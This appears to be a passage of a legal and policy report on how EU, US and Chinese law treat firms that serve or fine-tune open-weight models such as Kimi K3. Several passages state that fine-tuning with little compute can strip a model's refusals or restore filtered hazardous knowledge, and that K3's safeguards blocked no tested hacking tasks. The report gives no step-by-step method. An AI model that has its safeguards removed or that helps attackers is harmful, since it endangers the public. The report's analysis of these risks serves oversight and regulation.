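| What the modifier knows | Line for becoming an EU model provider | How far the 10²⁰ FLOP fine-tune falls below it |
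|---|---|---|
| Original used 4×10²⁵ FLOP | About 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP | About 130,000 times |
| Original figure unknown, model has systemic risk | About 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP | About 33,000 times |
| Original figure unknown, any other general-purpose model | About 3.3×10²² FLOP | About 330 times |

On a model of K3's size, 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train on about 160 million tokens, far more than the dozens of examples that can be enough to remove refusals. Even the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 305 million tokens to restore filtered knowledge, would take only about 2×10²⁰ FLOP on K3.

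The fallback figures can also produce odd results. A modifier that uses 5×10²⁴ FLOP on the model in the example is well below the threshold if the developer has published the model's training compute, but above it if that figure is unavailable and the modifier can't estimate it.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. But the rule measures the computing used to make a change, and removing a safeguard takes very little. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule forward-looking.

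Cursor's Composer 2 appears to exceed the threshold at which a modifier becomes a model provider. By Cursor's account, it used about three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as was used for the base model, Kimi K2.5, which is nine times the threshold. If the figures are right and count training the way the guidelines do, Cursor is the EU model provider for Composer 2 when it sells the product in the EU. The base model's compute also counts towards the new model's total, which would be about four times K2.5's. If K2.5 took more than 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, Composer 2 would therefore exceed the separate 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

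#### Could a small change still be significant?

The one-third computing threshold is only an indicator. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, describes significant change as the core test. The Commission could therefore argue that removing refusals from a powerful model significantly changes its systemic risk. The Act defines that risk partly by foreseeable harm to public health and safety, and a model that answers questions about weapons could cause more such harm.

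The argument has serious weaknesses. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and removing refusals leaves most of those unchanged. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss, for example, kept its scores on general science questions. The European Commission also justifies shifting responsibility to modifiers by saying that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the change in risk, but any developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will remove its refusals. The Commission's published answers to common questions are more categorical than the guidelines. They say that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third of the computing used to train the original model, so a modifier who relied on them would have a good defence.

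The argument is stronger when fine-tuning gives a model knowledge that its developer deliberately left out. Someone who trains a filtered model on virology changes its capabilities, and may do so for less than $100 of computing. That could be a significant change even though the computing is far below the threshold. Courts do not have to follow the Commission's indicator, but a small modifier would have little warning that the rule applied to it. The mismatch between the computing used and the capability gained is one reason for proposals to replace the one-third rule.

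Even a significant change creates duties only if the modifier places the resulting model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A local operator who modifies a model for private use does not meet this condition, and a hobbyist who shares one without any business purpose probably does not either. A company that sells access to a modified model supplies it commercially, but that alone does not make the company its modifier.

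When a customer fine-tunes a model through an inference provider's service, it can be unclear which of them modified the model. The guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or someone downstream is responsible. If the same factor applies between an inference provider and its customer, it would point towards the inference provider when that provider keeps the weights and lets the customer use the result only through its API.

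A modifier that becomes a model provider under EU law has to document only its changes and the data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the new model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can now request information, test models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also supervises AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, which would normally include a chatbot that an independent inference provider built on K3.

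The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests.

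The office has limited capacity, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). An inference provider is also poorly placed to bring it evidence. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints channel for companies that build AI systems on another company's model. A provider that sells only raw access to a model does not build a system, so it does not clearly qualify, although it may be the first to notice that a developer's documentation is wrong.

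On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act directs such measures at the EU model provider. If the Commission required Moonshot to withdraw K3, Moonshot could close its European service, remove its files from Hugging Face and perhaps end its agreements with large inference providers, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. OpenAI would also be unable to withdraw permission to use gpt-oss, because the model is licensed under Apache 2.0.

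### Who pays after harm

The AI Act imposes fines but does not compensate victims, who must claim under national law, including the rules that implement the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must bring the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot use the Directive itself to sue a private company. Kimi K3 reached the market in July, so claims over the original version will probably fall under the older rules, which do not clearly cover software.

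The revised Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data the victim did not use professionally. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital whose network an attacker disabled with K3 could not recover its losses under the Directive, although an injured patient might.

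The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that the developer created or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model for free would normally be exempt. Moonshot probably would not be, because it sells access to K3 and seeks revenue from companies that do the same. A company that builds a volunteer's model into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the model, while the volunteer remains exempt.

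An inference provider that sells a chatbot under its own name could be liable as the manufacturer. If it powers someone else's application, its service may count as a component, since the application cannot work without it. The provider could then share liability for a defect that its service introduced, such as a faulty filter or badly compressed weights. A European firm that brings a non-EU model to the EU market might also be liable as its importer. Courts have not yet decided how these roles, which lawmakers designed largely for physical goods, apply to a model that customers use through an API.

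A victim of deliberate misuse has a harder case to make. A defective product is one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court would have to decide whether that includes refusing a criminal's requests. A criminal's involvement does not in itself remove the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, but the victim still has to connect the harm to a particular model and company. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if it fails to do so, they must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so a provider that keeps no logs would have little to disclose.

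#### Modifiers

Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. The Directive has no one-third rule, and the Commission's guidelines say they do not apply to liability law. If product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. A fine-tune using 10²⁰ FLOP could meet that test.

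Whether the developer foresaw the change also matters when a modifier removes a model's refusals. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals in testing before release to measure the risk, so a modifier who did the same could argue that OpenAI's risk assessment covered the change. The modifier's position would be weaker if the developer had never considered it. A modifier is not liable for defects in parts of the product that it did not affect.

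Companies that suffer losses, and individuals whose losses fall outside the Directive, must rely on national contract or negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Does the hosting exemption protect inference providers?

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, protects a hosting company from liability for illegal material that its users store, as long as the company does not know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. This protection fits a repository such as Hugging Face, which stores models that other people upload. A router that only passes on requests might come under a separate exemption for companies that transmit other people's information.

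The hosting exemption fits an inference provider less well, because the provider's servers produce the answer. The exemption covers information "provided by a recipient of the service". The user provides the prompt, but the answer depends on the model that the inference provider chose to run. The Act's preamble also excludes information that comes from the service itself. The best argument for the exemption is that the provider processes requests automatically, without reading them or making editorial decisions. But a provider that turns a short prompt into a new set of instructions does more than store the user's words. Lawmakers adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and did not directly address this case.

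The same material can change legal category when it is shared. If a chatbot generates an illegal image and a user posts it on a social network, the network is hosting the user's post, even if the same company also ran the image model. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Very large platforms have additional duties to assess and reduce the risks of their services, but most specialist inference providers are not such platforms.

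The Digital Services Act also forbids authorities to impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store. If courts classified inference providers as intermediaries, a national law requiring them all to screen every request could conflict with that ban. If courts decide instead that inference providers produce their own content, the providers lose the hosting exemption, and a screening requirement becomes easier to defend.

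## What does United States law require of inference providers and modifiers?

No federal statute requires American inference providers to screen requests for misuse, keep logs or verify customers' identities. The new state laws on advanced AI cover companies that train the largest models, not firms that only serve or lightly fine-tune someone else's model. Older laws on child abuse material, sanctions and consumer deception apply whatever model a firm runs. Courts could also hold a provider or modifier liable for harm, though they have decided few such cases about AI. For firms that serve Chinese models, trade controls may matter more than safety law.

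### The federal testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing their most advanced models. As Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions would use existing criminal law, which targets the attacker, not the firm whose model the attacker used.

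Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. Developers can submit such a model for a 30-day review before release. By its own terms, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release.

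Chinese developers would probably have stayed away in any case. One lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models, and MacCarthy (2026) criticises this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies open models might be added later. In mid-October the government had still not released the framework's text, and Conner (2026) listed the models it covers among the open questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

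A separate accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls described in the CNA article are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, not to stop customers from misusing them. No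 firm that specialises in serving open-weight models, such as Fireworks or Together AI, is among the named signatories.

Providers may also be losing a source of public evidence. The federal centre that tested K3 in July, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

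### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also put its duties on developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained, or began training, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before releasing it. Companies that spend billions on AI would also need safety frameworks and outside audits.

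Open-weight developers are not exempt. Releasing the weights of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new report. But a firm that serves those weights has no reporting duty, because it did not train the model.

An emergency order could still bind an inference provider. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's deployment if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, roughly meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. By default, the order would also cover fine-tuned, quantized and merged versions. It would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. A provider selling the model under an agreement with the developer would probably meet that description. A provider that had downloaded the weights under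 an MIT licence and never dealt with the developer could argue that it was acting alone. The penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day.

#### What states could still do

As introduced, the bill would also limit, or "pre-empt", state law by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the targets are laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. States could still regulate how firms deploy AI, so a state law requiring inference providers to keep logs or verify customers would probably survive.

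For the purpose of pre-empting state law, the bill counts any entity that trains or owns a model as a developer, however little computing power it uses, unless it is "solely a deployer". A small firm that removes a model's refusals arguably trains it. If so, states could not require that firm to report incidents or submit to audits for catastrophic risk. The federal duties would not apply to it either, because it used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. An inference provider that sells fine-tuning might also no longer count as solely a deployer.

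Trahan has since changed course, publishing a new outline on 19 November that would let state laws stand where they are more protective than the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. That would close most of the gap for modifiers, although the full text has not been published. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress begins and Democrats take control of the House.

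Congress has not yet passed a statute that overrides state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a statement on which state laws conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the proposed statement cancels a state statute.

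### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Unlike the federal framework, SB 53 makes no exception for open weights.

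SB 53 does not cover Fireworks for running K3, and it may not cover Moonshot either. By the rule of thumb applied to the EU threshold, K3 would reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after training on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the text Moonshot used for K2. Training after the first stage also counts, so K3 could be closer to the threshold than this estimate suggests, but it would take a very large amount of this training to reach it.

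A modifier would qualify in California only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself. Cursor appears to be well over the EU's threshold for modifiers, but its own training for Composer 2 probably did not reach California's. If that training used three times as much computing as the base model, Kimi K2.5, then K2.5 would have had to take more than 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP for Cursor to qualify, which is improbable for a model much smaller than K3.

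New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, so it excludes the same firms. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

| Law | Who has duties | Firm that only serves another's model | Modifier | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train above 10²⁶ FLOP | Outside | Inside only if its own training passes 10²⁶ FLOP | In force |
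| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers that train above 10²⁶ FLOP | Outside | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Developers that train above 10²⁶ FLOP | Outside, but an emergency order could bind it | Outside unless it trains above 10²⁶ FLOP; an emergency order could bind it | Bill in committee |

SB 53 set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the authorities. An inference provider may use this channel but is not required to.

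California's law reaches further beyond the original developer, but only on the labelling of generated images, video and audio, so text models are not affected. Its AI Transparency Act requires producers of popular generators to embed a hidden marker in what their systems make. A producer that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep that ability, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed it. This is hard to reconcile with a licence such as Apache 2.0, which the licensor cannot withdraw at will. From January 2027, a site that offers weights for download may not knowingly supply a generator that leaves out the marker. That duty would apply to repositories such as Hugging Face.

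### Duties that apply whatever the model

A federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it. The law covers firms that sell computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to include inference providers. A service with fewer than 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first violation. The law does not require services to search for the material, so a provider that deletes everything without reviewing it will seldom know enough to have a duty to report. The law mostly concerns images and video, so it matters most to firms that serve image generators or accept pictures in prompts.

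Some rules on intimate images of adults may also apply. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, covers firms that supply services to deepfake pornography sites. If a supplier receives evidence of what a site is doing and keeps serving it for more than 30 days, the law presumes that the supplier is liable. An inference provider whose API powers a "nudify" app could be covered. The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request, but it is aimed at sites that publish users' posts, which a bare API does not do.

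Sanctions are the closest thing in US law to a general know-your-customer duty. American firms may not provide services to people on the Treasury's sanctions list or, with limited exceptions, to customers in countries such as Iran and North Korea. A provider can face civil penalties even if it did not know who the customer was. No rule requires a particular identity check, but a provider has good reason to screen names, payment details and locations. These checks may miss users who come through a router or marketplace.

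Export rules increasingly cover remote access to computing. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said the rule brings remote access into line with limits on shipping the hardware. The clearest concern is customers who rent processors. Selling answers from a shared API is a different service, and letting customers load their own weights on reserved chips falls somewhere between the two.

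Inference providers are also subject to Justice Department rules, in force since April 2025, that restrict deals giving Chinese-controlled companies bulk access to Americans' sensitive data, such as health records on more than 10,000 people. The rules cover knowing transfers, so a routing error like Novita's would probably not break them, but a standing arrangement to forward requests containing such data to a Chinese developer might. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive customers, such as a provider that advertises zero data retention but stores prompts. Lacking safeguards against misuse is not deceptive if the provider never promised them.

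### Liability for misuse

Most claims over harm would arise under state law. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that a firm owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the injury. American courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under a federal anti-terrorism law, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group use services open to everyone. An inference provider would make the same argument about an attacker who had signed up like any other customer.

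The provider's own conduct could weaken that defence, for example if it ignored repeated alarms about one account. Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm, and following industry custom doesn't by itself prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most tugs had none. A victim's lawyer could cite Anthropic's estimate that its newer filters add roughly 1% to computing costs. The provider would answer that filters block legitimate work and that reviewing alarms costs far more than the computing.

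Causation may be the harder obstacle. The victim has to show that a filter would probably have prevented the harm, but the attacker might have reworded the request or gone to another provider of the same model.

Under American product liability law, as in the EU, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts traditionally treated much software as a service or as information rather than as a product, but this is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims that the app's design was defective. The judge also let her proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, based on its alleged contribution to the technology behind the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so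 no appeals court reviewed either point. Whether a firm that only runs the model supplies a component remains an open question.

Traditionally, a manufacturer is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Removing a model's refusals changes it, which tends to move responsibility from the developer to the modifier. But many states also consider whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change, and developers of open-weight models plainly can. The "as is" disclaimers in open licences offer little protection against victims' claims because they bind only people who accepted the licence, which a hospital patient injured in a cyberattack has not done.

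Lawmakers have begun to address how to divide fault among developers, inference providers and modifiers. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it can still dispute causation and point to others' share of the fault. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as if it were the developer. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would help a victim sue a company like Moonshot, though damages could still be hard to collect.

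#### Does Section 230 protect generated answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create or develop. It also does not affect federal criminal law.

The argument against applying Section 230 to a chatbot's answer is that the user did not write it, which is also the argument against applying the EU's hosting exemption. Section 230's two original sponsors have said they do not think it covers generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch voiced a similar doubt during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Defenders of Section 230 protection argue that a model is a neutral tool that recombines other people's text in response to a user's instructions.

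An inference provider can argue, as a developer cannot, that Section 230 protects it because the information came from another party, the developer who set the weights, and its own servers only did the arithmetic. This argument is weakened by the fact that the answer did not exist until those servers produced it, and it is weaker still if the provider fine-tuned the model or added its own instructions. No appeals court ruling has settled the question, and in *Garcia*, Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead. A provider therefore cannot count on Section 230 to get a lawsuit dismissed early, which is much of the law's value to a website.

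### Trade controls on Chinese models

American rules on Chinese software and data are spread across many agencies and legal authorities (Harrell, 2025). In July 2026, after the launch of K3, the Trump administration considered using several of these rules against open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that distillation, or training a model on a competitor's outputs, is a form of intellectual property theft.

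| Tool | What it restricts | Likely effect on an American firm serving a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of American technology to a named company | Small, if the firm sends nothing back |
| ICTS rule | Technology transactions with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries | Could stop the service; doubtful for a bare download |
| Sanctions | Almost all dealings with a named company | Would end any paid agreement; doubtful for a bare download |
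| Procurement rules | What agencies and their contractors may use | Loss of government business |

The Entity List does not stop Americans from using models that a listed company has published. The company cannot receive American technology without a licence, but using its published model is an import. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, is on the list, yet its newest model is free to download, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) complained in a joint report in November. Listing Moonshot would matter more, because a provider working with it might need to send it technical information.

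In 2025 the administration considered an order aimed at inference providers but never issued it. According to Axios, the order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Few firms could honestly guarantee the security of a model they did not train.

Procurement is the simplest tool because the government chooses its own suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, and the House committees want to extend this to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they would also remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Contractors would then have to know where the models in their tools came from, which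 Cursor's customers at first did not. Political pressure can also influence companies without a rule. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

#### Harrell's "information" argument

The information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rule lets the Commerce Department block transactions that it considers a security risk. Like most sanctions, it rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Congress later amended that law so that the president cannot use it to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whether commercial or not and in any format. According to Webster and Xu, Harrell has suggested that downloading an open model could fall under this exemption. If so, neither the ICTS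 rule nor sanctions could stop an American firm from downloading the weights, and it is unclear whether courts would let the government forbid their use.

No court has decided whether IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers model weights. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok, because the app carries users' videos and other informational material. Weights are less like a film or a book than those videos are, since they are files of numbers that run as software. When the Justice Department proposed its rules on sensitive data in 2024, it argued that the exemption protects the free exchange of ideas, not every kind of data.

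Moonshot's licence for K3 makes the government's task easier. Webster and Xu argue that a provider that has signed the separate agreement could hardly deny that it was engaged in a transaction. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list, performing the contract would clearly be doing business with a sanctioned company. Payment alone may not put the agreement outside the exemption, which also covers commercial exchanges. A stronger argument is that the agreements are likely to involve more than an existing file. Technical support, audits of token use and a continuing share of revenue look like services, which the exemption does not obviously protect.

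Sanctions on Moonshot would probably force Fireworks to stop selling K3. But a company running K3 on its own servers, with no agreement with Moonshot and no payments to it, could still use Harrell's argument. So could a provider serving a Chinese model under an MIT licence.

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law. It did so for TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge in January 2025. The TikTok law penalized app stores and internet hosting companies, which American courts could reach, unlike the app's Chinese owner. A similar law on models would apply to repositories and inference providers, and MacCarthy notes that an American ban could reach both Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

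## What does Chinese law require of the firm that serves a model?

Since August 2023, China has regulated firms that offer generative AI to the public, whether or not they trained the model. The firm is responsible for what the model generates, must act on illegal output and illegal use, and must often file with the internet regulator. Neither the EU nor the United States puts comparable duties on inference providers. But the Chinese rules protect the public in mainland China and have placed almost no limits on developers that publish weights for use abroad. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls that could change this.

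### Who counts as a provider

The main rules are the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China (境内公众 in the Chinese text, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual offering such a service, including "through programmable interfaces and other means" (unofficial English translation, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

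The definition of a provider does not mention training. A Chinese cloud company that sells Kimi K3 to the public through an API is therefore a provider, just as Moonshot is. A modifier that offers its own version to the public is also a provider, however little computing it used. The EU's one-third threshold, by contrast, leaves out nearly all modifiers.

If a product builder uses the cloud company's API to run a consumer app, both firms seem to fit the definition of a provider, and the Measures do not divide the duties between them. The Measures also leave unclear whether an API sold only to businesses is a service to the public.

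Companies, universities and research bodies are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In *平衡与发展*, a law firm's analysis, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) credit the explicit exemption to comments on an earlier draft and say it eased the burden on research and on companies that use AI internally. A Chinese logistics company with a K3 coding assistant for its own staff would be exempt, as would a local operator running K3 at home.

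### Duties while the service is running

Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content. The firm running the service is therefore responsible for its output, even if a customer wrote the prompt and another company trained the model. It remains unsettled whether the firm would be responsible under the EU's hosting exemption or America's Section 230.

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. If it discovers a customer using the service for illegal activities, it must take measures such as a warning, restrictions or suspension, keep the relevant records and report the customer. An inference provider with its own copy of an open-weight model can do all of this. A router can cut off a customer but can't retrain the model, because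 it doesn't hold the weights.

These duties begin when the provider discovers a problem. The Measures do not explicitly require providers to screen every request, but a provider responsible for the output has a strong reason to filter it. The Measures also forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or illegally keep prompts that identify users. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

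The Measures require a service agreement with registered users but do not require real names. Other laws do, including the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which covers "deep synthesis", or media that software generates or alters. Providers of deep synthesis services must verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity document, before letting them publish information. Chinese phone numbers are tied to named people, so even a phone check gives the authorities more information than an email address would.

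Providers must also offer an easy way to complain, publish deadlines for replies and report the outcome. Users can complain directly to the authorities.

Some duties are easier for developers to meet than for inference providers. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain where the training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. A firm that downloaded the weights can usually answer only with what the developer has published.

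The penalties in the Measures themselves are mild. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final version dropped the draft's fines and the power to end a service permanently. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the firm refuses or the case is serious. Firms can still be fined under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If a foreign service breaks the rules, CAC can have it blocked. An American inference provider that ignored Chinese law would therefore risk losing access to Chinese users, but probably little else.

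### Filing, registration and labels

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice this covers most consumer chatbots. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) set out what to test in its basic security requirements for these services, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024). A firm had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to decline. Firms building on another company's model had to choose one that its developer had already filed. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

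A firm that uses a filed model directly can often register with the provincial internet office instead of going through the full filing. It must then show users the model's name and filing number, the kind of information that Cursor's customers lacked. A firm that fine-tunes the model first normally has to go through the full filing. CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024.

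Labelling rules came into force on 1 September 2025. AI-generated content needs a label that people can see or hear, and the file's metadata must identify the service that produced it. Platforms where people share content must check the metadata and flag material that appears to be AI-generated. A provider may supply content without the visible or audible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must keep a record of this for at least six months.

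These labels, like text watermarks, depend on whoever runs the model. An inference provider that returns plain text through an API has no screen to display a notice on, so the product builder will often have to add it.

### Evidence of enforcement

CAC enforces the rules against small firms that serve models, whether or not they trained them. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had produced illegal content, and suspended the writing feature for 15 days. Another district office in the city ordered a company to stop offering ChatGPT through its website because it had not completed an assessment and filing.

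CAC also ran a national campaign against AI misuse in 2025 that covered unfiled and unregistered services, among other targets. In the first phase, it acted against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content. These totals show that regulators can find and shut down many services, but not how many of the products ran another company's model or whether any of the cases prevented a serious crime.

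### Political control and safety

Much of the system is about controlling speech. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits output such as incitement to subversion, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, obscenity and false information. In an academic study, Zou and Zhang conclude that the Measures particularly concern the safety and security of information content. TC260's 2024 requirements follow the same priorities, listing 31 risks that include political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights, but with no category for help with building weapons or breaking into computers.

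A model could therefore do well in these tests and still help an attacker. Moonshot serves the Chinese public under these rules, yet K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking tasks that CAISI and AISI set it. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

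The system still shows that a government can hold whoever serves a model responsible, without measuring training computation, and can process filings from hundreds of services. It is weaker evidence that such duties would work elsewhere, because China can block foreign services and its providers already work under strict rules on identity and online speech. An open-ended duty to prevent "harmful" output would be hard to separate from censorship, and a rule limited to, say, help with biological weapons or network intrusion would need a narrower definition of harm and different tests.

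### What TC260 says about open models

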